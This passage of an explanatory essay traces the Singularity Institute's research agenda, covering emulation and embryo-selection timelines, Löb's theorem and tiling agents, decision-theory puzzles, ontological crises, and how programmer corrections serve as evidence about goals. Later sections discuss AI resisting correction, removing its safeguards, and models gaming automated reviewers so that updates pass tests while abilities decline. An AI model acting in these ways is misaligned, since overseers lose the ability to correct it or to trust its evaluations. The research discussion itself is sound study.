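Another participant in that discussion questioned how much emulation would help even if it came first. It would give both safety research and unsafe AI projects more subjective time, so the odds would improve only if safety researchers controlled an unusually large share of the emulations. The reply was that a group that dominated emulation would already have most of what it could want from AI, and could think for a long time before building one. That is plausible for a group with no close competitor, but a company that has to pay for its hardware by selling its emulations' work would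 find it much harder to wait.

In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, Hanson favoured hurrying emulation. He argued that the order in which computing power, brain scanning and models of brain cells mature affects how disruptive emulation would be. If computing power comes last, the first emulations will be expensive or slow, and people will have time to adjust as hardware improves. If cell models come last, plenty of cheap hardware may already exist, and emulations could appear suddenly in huge numbers. He therefore wanted to speed up cell modelling most, scanning somewhat less, and if anything to delay computing. Cell modelling is close to the research that Salamon expected to help brain-inspired AI, but Hanson could accept this more easily because he thought a single machine was unlikely to take over suddenly.

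### Choosing embryos

Biological enhancement would produce more intelligent humans rather than a new kind of mind, and its simplest form would change little about how people are born. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produce several embryos. A clinic could read the embryos' genomes, predict which would grow into the most intelligent adult and implant that one. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could raise intelligence.

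IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points in the general population, and the genetic differences between siblings are smaller. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), Shulman and Bostrom assumed that embryos from the same parents differ in predicted IQ with a standard deviation of 7.5. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is 7.5 multiplied by the average value of the highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution:

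| Number of embryos | Average of the highest draw | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 19 |

The returns diminish quickly. The first ten embryos bring about 12 points, and another 90 add only seven.

The figures assume that clinics can identify all the relevant genetic differences and that the chosen embryo survives. A spread of 7.5 is what one would expect if such differences explained half of the variation in IQ, because siblings differ in about half of the genetic variance:

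15 × √(0.5 / 2) = 7.5

Later estimates are lower. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculates that routinely measured common genetic variants explain about a third of the variation, which limits the gain from ten embryos to about 9 points. The best predictor available in 2016 would have achieved about 3. Clinics collect few eggs, and some embryos fail to implant or miscarry, which reduces the expected gain to between 0.4 and 0.7 points. A more sceptical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, uses a within-family heritability of 0.14 in its simulation. In the formula above, that value limits the gain from ten embryos to about 6 points, even with a perfect predictor.

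A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the share of people with very high scores. If everyone in a generation gained 12 points, the share with an IQ above 145 would rise about tenfold, from 0.14 to 1.4 per cent. But if only one child in a hundred came from embryo selection, the number above 145 would rise by only about 9 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection by itself to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

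They thought a second technology, iterated embryo selection, could make the effects much larger. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each round might take six months or less instead of a human generation. However, the children would be less closely related to their parents. To avoid the effects of inbreeding, scientists would also need to use many donors or devote some of the selection to preventing them.

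MIRI's *New Paper* called this possibly the only form of intelligence amplification, apart from emulation, powerful enough to change the odds of getting Friendly AI first. It left open whether those odds would rise or fall. More intelligent people might be wiser about AI, but they might also build it faster. Amplification could help unsafe AI more, because its developers can divide the work among many people more easily than those who need a theory of Friendliness.

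Every version of the biological route also requires waiting for children to grow up. A child born in 2027 would finish a doctorate in about 2053.

### The state of these technologies in 2026

Brain mapping has advanced a great deal since 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first map of a worm's nervous system cost $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Much of the saving came from AI that traces neurons through the images. In September 2026 scientists published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map so far. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* discusses another map, published in *Nature* in June, that traces how the fly's nervous system interacts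 with the rest of its body. This map suggests that local circuits control more of the fly's behaviour than researchers had supposed, so emulating only the brain may not be enough to reproduce an animal's behaviour.

Emulating a human brain is still a long way off. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 10^11 neurons in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate would cost $10 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish. Besides a map, researchers also need to know how strongly each connection acts and how it changes, but maps rarely include the molecular details needed to work this out. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has simultaneously recorded every spike from at least 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. They think that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

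Partial success in brain emulation is hard to judge, as became obvious in March 2026, when the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly whose body moved under the control of a simulated brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* puts the model at more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The OpenWorm project had earlier worked on a worm with 302 neurons. Millions of people saw posts suggesting that the company had uploaded a fly, but Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly "very much a work-in-progress". Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded by asking the field to agree on definitions and tests of success. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria is that people who know an animal should be able to recognise it in its emulation. Several fly-like behaviours in a virtual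 body do not meet that standard, and a human brain has roughly 800,000 times as many neurons.

A Stanford project instead plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data collected over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), which notes doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. A model trained to predict brain activity could be valuable to medicine without reproducing the causes of that activity. In that case, it would be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, and the safety argument for copying a trustworthy person would not apply to it.

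Companies now sell embryo selection. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* compares the reductions in risk that several of them advertise and explains why buyers should ask whether a company has tested its predictions on siblings. A score may work well across a population because it identifies families or ethnic groups that are better off for social reasons, which does not help a couple choose between their own embryos. Iterated selection is not yet possible, mainly because nobody can make usable human sperm and eggs from stem cells. *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast that the first birth from such cells will happen by 2033. A child born that year who became a researcher at 26 would do so in 2059, and many rounds of selection are much harder to achieve than one such birth.

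Work on brain implants has followed the more modest part of Vinge's plan. Implants restore lost abilities by letting some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but they do not yet make anyone more intelligent.

### Could any of them still come first?

On present trends, none of these routes will produce greatly enhanced people or human emulations before advanced AI. Companies already use AI to speed up their research. Emulation researchers still lack basic data even for small animals, and embryo selection would take decades to produce its first researchers. Participants in the 2011 workshop feared that brain science would lead to AI too early, but developers have since built the leading systems without using a detailed map of any brain.

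Salamon raised the possibility that a partly controlled AI could help to create emulations, which would then help to design a more sophisticated AI. This now looks more realistic, since AI already does much of the work of tracing neurons. But an AI that could solve the remaining problems of brain emulation within a few years could probably also do much of the research needed to build its successor. For this plan to work, its owners would have to use it for emulation and hold back from improving it, even though improving it would be quicker and more profitable.

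The case for human enhancement now depends on stopping or greatly slowing AI. Yudkowsky, who in 2000 wanted AI to come first, has argued in recent years that humanity should halt AI development and use the time to make people more intelligent. The proposal is consistent, but it needs a very long halt. In Bostrom's 2026 calculation, the best delay for people now alive was usually less than ten years. A child born from a selected embryo at the start of such a delay would be under ten when it ended. A delay of that length could help emulation only if brain research went much faster than it has since 2008.

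## Which problems in mathematics and computer science were to be solved first?

Unless wiser or faster human minds arrived first, present-day researchers would have to design the machine themselves. The Singularity Institute thought they lacked the necessary theory, above all an account of how an agent (anything that chooses actions to reach goals) could rewrite itself repeatedly without corrupting those goals. Work on this question led the Institute to several puzzles in logic and the theory of rational choice.

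### A million rewrites

The Institute had in mind a seed AI that might rewrite itself a million times. Even a very low rate of error matters over so many steps. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the machine's goals, the chance that they survived every rewrite would be:

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

To raise this to 99 per cent, the error rate would have to fall to about one in a hundred million. Researchers could not confirm such a rate by testing, because they would need hundreds of millions of trials. Mathematical proof is one of the few methods that people trust over very long chains of steps. In the summary that opens Muehlhauser's list, Dewey cited the reliability of formal proof as a reason to think long chains of self-improvement are possible.

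Dewey's summary also refers to a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he does not want people to die and expects that he would kill if he took it. Omohundro described this tendency to preserve one's goals. But Gandhi knows what the pill does, whereas a machine about to install a million lines of new code may not know what the code will do. It could therefore lose its goals by mistake, even if it had every reason to protect them.

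Gandhi also judges the future by the values he has now. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues compare agents that differ in this respect. An agent of the kind they call hedonistic wants its later self to rate events highly by whatever utility function it then has, so it should take a pill that makes it delighted with everything. A second kind uses its present utility function but does not realise that its actions can change that function, so it may take the pill by accident. Only an agent that foresees the change and judges it by its present goals behaves like Gandhi. Designers therefore have to build in goal stability.

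The existing toy model of a careful self-modifier was the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It runs an ordinary program alongside a second program that searches for proofs. When the search proves that a particular rewrite would raise expected utility, the machine makes that rewrite, which may replace any part of its code, including the proof searcher. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a machine of this kind misses infinitely many improvements, because a computer can list every improvement that a fixed proof system can establish, but no computer can list every true improvement. The Institute found this limitation acceptable, and its researchers were more concerned about what such a machine could prove about its successors.

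### Löb's theorem

The difficulty comes from a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ stand for "T has a proof of the statement φ". Löb's theorem is that if T can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", then T can prove φ itself. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves":

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

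This is surprising, because "if it has a proof, it is true" sounds like something that any sensible reasoner should accept about every statement. The derivation uses three facts about T:

- **Fact A:** if T proves φ, then T also proves □φ.
- **Fact B:** T proves that if φ → ψ and φ both have proofs, then ψ has one too.
- **Fact C:** T proves □φ → □□φ, which means that if φ has a proof, then "φ has a proof" has a proof as well.

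It also needs a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". Kurt Gödel had shown how to write such sentences in arithmetic.

| Step | What T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | Definition of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Step 1 and fact A |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Step 2 and fact B |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Step 3 and fact B |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Fact C |
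| 6 | □L → □φ | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | The assumption of the theorem |
| 8 | □L → φ | Steps 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Step 8 is what L means |
| 10 | □L | Step 9 and fact A |
| 11 | φ | Steps 8 and 10 |

The statement φ can be anything, including 0 = 1. If T could prove that any proof of 0 = 1 would be correct, it could prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

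### Why an agent cannot vouch for its equal

Now consider a parent agent that is deciding whether to build a child. Both reason in T, and the child takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The parent's reasoning runs as follows:

1. The parent reads the child's code and proves that if the child takes action *a*, then □Safe(*a*).
2. Before it approves the child, it has to prove that if the child takes action *a*, then Safe(*a*).
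3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*) for every action the child might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this about an action only if T proves that the action is safe. If T proved it about every action, T would also prove that setting off a bomb is safe.

The parent can still check the child's proofs one at a time, but then it has to work out in advance what the child will do. A child whose every decision the parent can foresee is not much of an improvement. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013. Under their "Vingean principle", named after Vinge, a parent must be able to trust a more capable child for general reasons, without predicting its decisions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes the same difficulty for a machine that rewrites itself. Before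 the change, the machine tries to establish that everything it proves afterwards will be true, but it cannot establish this even for its present reasoning.

An agent can prove that a successor with weaker axioms is consistent, but Hibbard (2014) explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that each agent in the series must then be able to prove less than its predecessor. If the first agent had 100 extra levels of assumptions, one would be lost in each generation. Starting at an infinite level does not help, because any descending sequence of such levels stops after finitely many steps. Later agents would also be able to prove less in ordinary mathematics, since stronger axioms settle some questions about whole numbers that weaker ones leave open.

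The Institute made this problem one of its first priorities because its plan depended on a long chain of successor AIs. If a seed AI could not justify trusting an equally strong version of itself, it would have to stop improving, become weaker, or proceed without the guarantee that proofs were meant to provide.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in theories of knowledge and belief that do not involve self-modification. Researchers in game theory, computer science and philosophy mostly model agents with a few standard logics, which become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

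### Partial escapes

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent to approve a successor with the same safe design, which would approve another, and so on. They called this property "tiling" because the design repeats like floor tiles. They found two ways to achieve it, both with odd side effects.

The first uses an endless series of systems, T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., each of which trusts the next but not itself. Without further restrictions, this fails. T₀ can prove that its own proofs stay valid when every index is raised by one, so by trusting T₁ it also trusts itself, and Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore added a condition. System T*n* trusts the next one only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. T₀ can check this for any particular number but cannot prove it for all numbers, so it can no longer raise the indices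 in all its proofs. Every agent in the series keeps at least the strength of T. However, T₀ then proves that some number does encode a contradiction, so the agent believes that standard set theory is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes.

The second adds a whole number *k* whose size the agent does not know. If *k* is above zero and the agent's system proves a statement about *k*, the agent may accept the same statement about *k* − 1. So when a child proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, its parent concludes that the action is safe for *k* − 1 steps. People outside the system can see that *k* may be as large as they like, so in practice the trust need not run out. But nobody could explain what it would mean for a real agent to believe in such a number.

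Other proposals limit what the child may do. Weaver mentions a child that only proves theorems for its parent and never acts, and a machine that may rewrite only certain parts of its code. Such limits avoid the logical problem, but Omohundro's doubts about bans on self-modification apply to them too. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) limited the environment instead and showed that some proof-based agents tile in worlds with a simple enough causal structure.

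A more recent idea defers the proof. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) describes a program that must accept chocolate when offered it and approve only successors that will keep doing so. Under the natural rule, the program approves a successor after proving that it and all its descendants will accept the chocolate, but Löb's theorem then prevents the program from approving an exact copy of itself. Payor instead defines a good program as one that accepts the chocolate and approves only successors it can prove are good. The program can then easily approve its copy, because the copy also requires a proof before approving a successor. Payor admits that someone had suggested the method 13 years earlier and that it is brittle. For example, the program still rejects a harmless successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists.

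The most promising way around this problem is to give up logical certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Their first result concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, meaning a response to every situation it might face. They assume that the world is fair, in the sense that it rewards agents for what they do and not for how they think. For every policy that includes a self-modification, there is then an equally good policy with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never has a positive reason to rewrite itself.

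Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later self. If an agent instead chooses one action at a time, it does need that trust, and its beliefs about its other choices can lead it to a bad outcome. Suppose it has to press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks that its other choice was green with probability *q*, green is worth 10*q* and red 5(1 − *q*), so it presses red whenever *q* is below one-third. To prove that this kind of agent tiles, they must assume that such traps do not occur, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They also try weaker assumptions, but the result is still far from a guarantee about any real machine.

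### Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory

An agent that examines its own design may also want to change its decision rule. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very accurate predictor sets out two boxes. The first is transparent and holds $1,000. The second is opaque. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in it if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

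| The agent takes | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. The money is already in place, and in either column taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so the theory recommends taking both. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, agents who take both boxes average $11,000, while those who take only the opaque box average $990,000.

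A defender of causal decision theory can reply that the predictor is rewarding people for being irrational. This is a reasonable answer for a human, who can do little about it. But if a causal agent can rewrite itself and learns about the game before the predictor examines it, rewriting itself would cause the predictor to fill the box, so by its own theory it should become an agent that takes only one box. Demski and colleagues regard a decision theory that recommends its own replacement as in some sense inconsistent. For the Institute the practical problem was worse, because researchers might prove something about a causal agent that no longer applied after its first rewrite. The replacement would also behave oddly, taking one box only if the predictor had examined it after the rewrite, because the rewrite could not have caused an earlier prediction.

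Evidential decision theory, the main alternative, evaluates an action by what it is evidence for. It recommends taking one box, since people who do so are usually rich. But it seems to give bad advice in other cases. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for chewing gum and a fatal disease, and the gum itself is harmless. Chewing is evidence of the gene, so the theory apparently advises someone who likes gum to avoid it, although avoiding it does nothing to prevent the disease. Some supporters dispute this, arguing that a person who notices the craving already has the evidence.

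Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory to get both cases right. The agent treats its choice as the output of a computation and considers what would follow from each possible output. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor decided whether to fill the opaque box by working out the result of the same computation, so the agent takes only that box. In the chewing gum case, the gene does not depend on the computation, so the agent chews the gum. The theory also applies when two copies of a program must decide whether to cooperate without communicating, since both will make the same decision.

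The programmer Wei Dai developed a related theory, updateless decision theory, in response to Yudkowsky's early writing on the subject. In one case that motivates the theory, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that already knows the coin landed heads only loses by paying. Before the flip, however, an agent that would pay can expect to gain (100 − 10) / 2, or $45 on average, so an agent that expects to refuse has a reason to rewrite itself. Under Dai's theory, the agent does what it would have committed to in advance, so it no longer has that reason to rewrite itself.

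Decision problems involving a near-perfect predictor are more relevant to software than to humans, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it and see what it does. They look contrived because no human faces such a predictor. The argument for working on them first is that a self-modifying AI may settle on a decision theory by itself, and its designers would want to know beforehand which one.

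### The five-and-ten problem

Timeless decision theory requires an agent to ask what would happen if its own program gave an output that it will not in fact give. The five-and-ten problem shows how badly this can go wrong. An agent that wants only money may take a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own design, and it reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I take the $5.
2. I always take the option that gives me more money.
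3. So if I take the $5, it must be worth more than the $10.
4. The $5 is therefore the better option, and I should take it.

An agent makes a mistake if it uses a fact about how it chooses as evidence about what its options are worth. This mistake is hard to remove from a machine that reasons about itself by formal proof. Suppose an agent must choose between $5 and $10. It looks for proofs about what each choice would bring and takes the option with the higher proven payoff. Let φ be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If φ has a proof and the agent finds it, the agent takes the $5. Both halves of φ are then true, the second because standard logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. The agent can follow this argument and so prove that if φ is provable, then φ is true (□φ → φ). By Löb's theorem, φ therefore has a proof, and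 if the agent finds that proof before a more sensible one, it takes the $5.

*Spurious Counterfactuals*, a short reference article, defines the general fault as an unfairly low rating of an action, which the agent can prove only because the rating makes itself true. The agent never takes the $10, so it never learns of its mistake.

Muehlhauser's list described the five-and-ten problem as a bug in timeless decision theory and cited a description by the writer Gary Drescher. A commenter pointed out that Drescher had described a different problem, and gave the four-step reasoning above. The correction matters because the problem can affect any agent that knows its own code and reasons about its choices in this way, whatever its decision theory and with or without Newcomb's predictor.

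MIRI presents the problem as the central example of why agents need to think about counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if something were different. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that is part of its environment needs a theory of counterfactuals whose premises are logically impossible. A deterministic program gives exactly one answer, so supposing it gives another contradicts its code, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

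An agent could instead be built to defy any proof about what it will do, so that it takes the $10 whenever it proves that it will not. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that an agent that goes along with such proofs can fall for spurious ones, while an agent that defies them can fail at the "troll bridge" problem. In that problem, the agent proves that a bridge will blow up if it crosses, and so gives up a safe crossing.

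The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that agents need to imagine mathematical falsehoods. In a criticism of functional decision theory, a later relative of timeless decision theory, he suggests that the agent suppose only that it is the kind of agent who chooses a particular option. This is an ordinary possibility, because such agents could exist. The suggestion seems good for an agent that is unsure what kind it is, but it is less useful for a machine that has read its own code, which was the case the Institute cared about.

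The Institute thought this problem should be solved early because comparing actions is the most basic thing an agent does. A self-improving machine also has to compare rewrites of itself, most of which it will reject, and a spurious proof could lead it to reject a good one.

### Uncertainty about logical facts

A natural remedy is for the agent to be unsure what it will do until it decides, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. The agent's decision follows from code it can read, and the theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0, as if the reasoner had unlimited time to work out what follows from known facts.

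Real reasoners cannot work out every logical consequence of what they know. Someone who has to bet on whether the trillion-trillionth digit of pi is odd should give it about a 50 per cent chance, although arithmetic already determines the answer. Such estimates still need to be consistent with one another. If a machine gives 90 per cent to A and 90 per cent to "A implies B", it should give at least 80 per cent to B. But it cannot check every such connection, because that would mean working out the consequences it lacks time to compute. A theory of logical uncertainty would explain which estimates are reasonable in the meantime and how they should change as the machine computes more.

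The problem seemed urgent because judgements about a successor usually involve this type of uncertainty. Whether a new program will ever overwrite its goals depends on its code, so a parent that has not finished the calculation is uncertain about a mathematical fact. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) thinks that "computational uncertainty" would have been a clearer name. He describes an earlier approach in which MIRI's researchers gave agents an idealised device that returns the result of any computation, including the agents' own. Agents with this device can represent themselves without contradiction, but nobody can build it, and a parent that foresees everything its child will do has no need to trust the child. MIRI later proposed logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements as computation proceeds.

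### When the agent's picture of the world changes

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers what happens when an agent's goal loses its meaning. An agent's ontology is its list of things and states it thinks exist, and programmers may define its goal in those terms. If the agent learns physics and adopts a better ontology, its goal may refer to things that no longer appear in its model.

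Suppose a robot's model of a corridor has two positions, left and right, with utility 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The robot then learns that the corridor has four positions. It needs a new utility function, but its programmers never specified the utility of positions 2 and 3.

One of de Blanc's approaches is to compare how the two models behave. The robot looks for a way to match new states with old ones so that its actions have similar effects in both models, and then values each new state by its match. If position 2 behaves like a one-third chance of being on the right, and position 3 like a two-thirds chance, the calculation is:

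New utility of a state = Σ P(old state | new state) × utility of the old state

| Position | Chance that it counts as "right" | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

This is a sensible translation, but it may be wrong. If the programmers wanted the robot on the right because the charger is at the far end, position 3 is worth nothing. The old utility function did not contain this reason, so no method of matching the two models can recover it.

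The problem mattered to the Institute because it expected a seed AI to learn far more about the world than its programmers knew. A machine whose goal is to protect people, defined as living human bodies, would need to decide whether a brain emulation counts as a person. A proof that the machine kept the same utility function through a million rewrites of its code would not answer that question.

Some agents can avoid the crisis because programmers define both their beliefs and their goals in one fixed vocabulary, which they can never abandon. Such an agent will either describe each discovery in the old terms or become more and more confused. But the difficulty only moves into the agent's model, because the goal now depends on whatever the agent finds there that best fits the old description.

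### Would a real machine ever have this form?

In 2014 Hibbard objected that recent success in AI had come from moving from logic towards statistical learning. An agent that acts on proofs also has to assume something about how likely different environments are, so its guarantees are no better than that assumption.

MIRI kept the problems at the centre of its plans. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* includes decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection (reasoning about a more capable successor) under "highly reliable agent designs". MIRI defended this work as a way to remove confusion rather than supply blueprints. Soares and Fallenstein accept that nobody could run the ideal decision procedure they are looking for, but they want a precise definition because it would demonstrate a full understanding of what a good decision is. Someone who cannot define the best choice even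 with unlimited computing power is probably not ready to design a way to approximate it.

Muehlhauser had made a related argument for writing down the questions. *Open Problems* recalls that Henri Poincaré identified three unsolved problems in physics, including why ultraviolet light knocks electrons off metal, and that the young Einstein read about them shortly before his 1905 papers. Muehlhauser's later list added cases where one person made a vague idea exact, such as Claude Shannon's definition of information.

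The comparison with Shannon only partly supports the defence. His theory was abstract, but telephone engineers could measure real lines and see how far they fell short of its limits. Researchers working on the theory of tiling agents had no machine to measure. They did show that some apparently obvious designs fail, which is useful, but they could not tell whether they had left out something more important.

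Critics also asked why Löb's theorem is not an obstacle for people, who change how they think all the time without proving anything about themselves. A defender of the research replied that a brain emulation that made a billion changes to itself using ordinary judgement would end up with very different values, stop working, or become cautious enough to stop the changes early. This argument is persuasive if the changes are irreversible and nobody else checks them, but much less so if other people can inspect and undo each change.

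Demski, who has worked on tiling for years, now partly agrees with the critics of proof. In 2024 he wrote that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions seemed less suspicious. He preferred proving safety properties of a whole system to proving that every action is safe. He knew of nobody else from the earlier work on tiling who was still pursuing it.

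### What applies to trained neural networks

Training adjusts billions of numerical weights in today's leading AI systems, and whatever goals a system has are somewhere in those weights. Because nobody wrote a utility function into these systems and they do not prove theorems before they act, the theorems about proof-based agents do not apply to them directly. But AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors, so someone or something has to decide which changes to accept.

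Moser and colleagues study automated gates, such as a set of tests or a second model, that review proposed changes to an AI agent. They prove that if the proposals can be arbitrary programs, no gate that always returns a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof, like Löb's, uses self-reference. They construct a program that runs the gate on its own code, then works well if the gate rejects it and fails if the gate accepts it. Randomized gates have the same limit, and hiding a gate's code makes the program that defeats it harder to find but does not eliminate it. The result does not cover gates that consult a human.

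This worst case does not show that any particular reviewer will fail, but it is relevant to language models because a model that learns to predict its reviewer can produce work that satisfies the reviewer but not the people who set the reviewer up. A time limit blocks the construction, because a program that has to run the whole gate inside itself cannot finish before the deadline. An exhaustive search within fixed limits can then find every improvement that the test can measure.

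But a series of such improvements can make the agent worse. In another of their constructions, each update teaches an agent to do one more task quickly and makes it unable to do another at all. The following figures apply it to ten tasks, with a test that stops the clock before the slow successes finish:

| Updates accepted | Quick successes | Slow successes | Test score | Tasks it can really do |
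|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The agent loses half of its abilities even though every update passes the test and no part of the agent is trying to deceive anyone. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test from time to time with a much longer limit, although they do not know how fast such losses could grow if the agent adapted to the schedule. The problem is close to the Institute's original worry about a million rewrites, but it can arise even if the machine does not reason by proof.

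Schmidhuber's later work shows how far practice has moved from his 2003 design. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper he co-wrote with Wang, Piękos and others, describes coding agents that edit their own code and produce a family tree of modified versions, with benchmark scores replacing proofs. The researchers found that the agent with the best score does not always have the descendants that improve most, so they judge each agent by its descendants' performance. This method finds better programmers, but a score on coding tasks does not measure whether an agent's other goals have survived.

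Current training also differs from the Institute's picture in that the outer learning algorithm stays fixed while the weights change. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, one commenter suggests that researchers could accept this limit and set aside full self-improvement. Demski answers that without understanding the algorithm a network has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains something like an agent with its own views on self-improvement. He argues more broadly for studying tiling because people are in effect fighting any AI that would remove its safeguards if it could, so they should prefer safeguards the AI would choose to keep, even if they never plan to let it rewrite itself. The same theory could help explain when humans are justified in trusting an AI, and when an AI would leave humans free to correct it.

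Demski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that theorems of this kind "have a long way to go" before they can give significant practical advice. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) reports an incremental advance in a second paper. The first paper had treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always worked as intended, whereas in the second any action might disrupt the agent's own reasoning. MATS's *Abram Demski*, the page for a research stream he leads in a training programme, expresses the hope that the theory will eventually produce advice for engineers working on language models. A second, more speculative line of work tries to guess that advice in advance, so that people can test it on present systems.

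De Blanc's problem may be the one that best carries over to trained networks. A trained network forms its own concepts, which can change during further training, so its developers cannot write a goal in terms of a fixed list of things in its model of the world. In his update, Demski places most of his hope for progress on this problem in a new theory of concepts by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, which might let researchers define notions such as agency and alignment so that the definitions still hold when the ontology changes.

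## How was the machine to be given good goals?

A machine proven to keep its goals will keep bad goals as well as good ones. De Blanc's robot could keep the utility function its programmers wrote and still fail to do what they wanted, because they had never recorded why they preferred one end of the corridor. Yudkowsky expected any written goal to contain mistakes of this kind. From 2001 he worked on designs in which the machine would find out for itself what its goals should have been.

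### Goals as guesses about what the programmers meant

A machine with a fixed goal resists correction, like the factory AI that resisted the change from green cars to red. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead treat its stated goals as hypotheses about something outside its own mind, namely whatever the programmers were trying to describe. He called this "external reference semantics" and compared it with two simpler designs:

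| What the AI takes its goal to be | What follows |
|---|---|
| Whatever it has stored under the label "Friendliness" | It can succeed by replacing the stored content with something easier |
| The stored description itself | It will not cheat in this way, but it also rejects improvements from its programmers |
| The thing that the description tries to describe | It accepts corrections as better information about its goal |

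Under the third design, a remark from a programmer is evidence. Yudkowsky gives an example in which the AI is 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly. It also has estimates of how often its programmers speak up and how often they are wrong. Out of 100,000 such cases, it expects the following:

| | Programmer approves | Programmer objects | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
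| The action is not Friendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Chance that the action is Friendly | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

One word from the programmer almost settles the question, even though the AI started with a strong opinion. If the programmer says nothing, the AI becomes slightly more confident that the action is good, because programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions.

The AI also has a reason to stay in contact with its programmers. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of achieving what the programmers meant. In most decisions, doubt about the description affects every option equally, so it doesn't change the AI's choice. But an action that prevents the programmers from correcting the AI also prevents it from learning where its description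 is wrong. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that has to choose between two readings of its goal chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time if it asks the programmers and 50 per cent if it does not.

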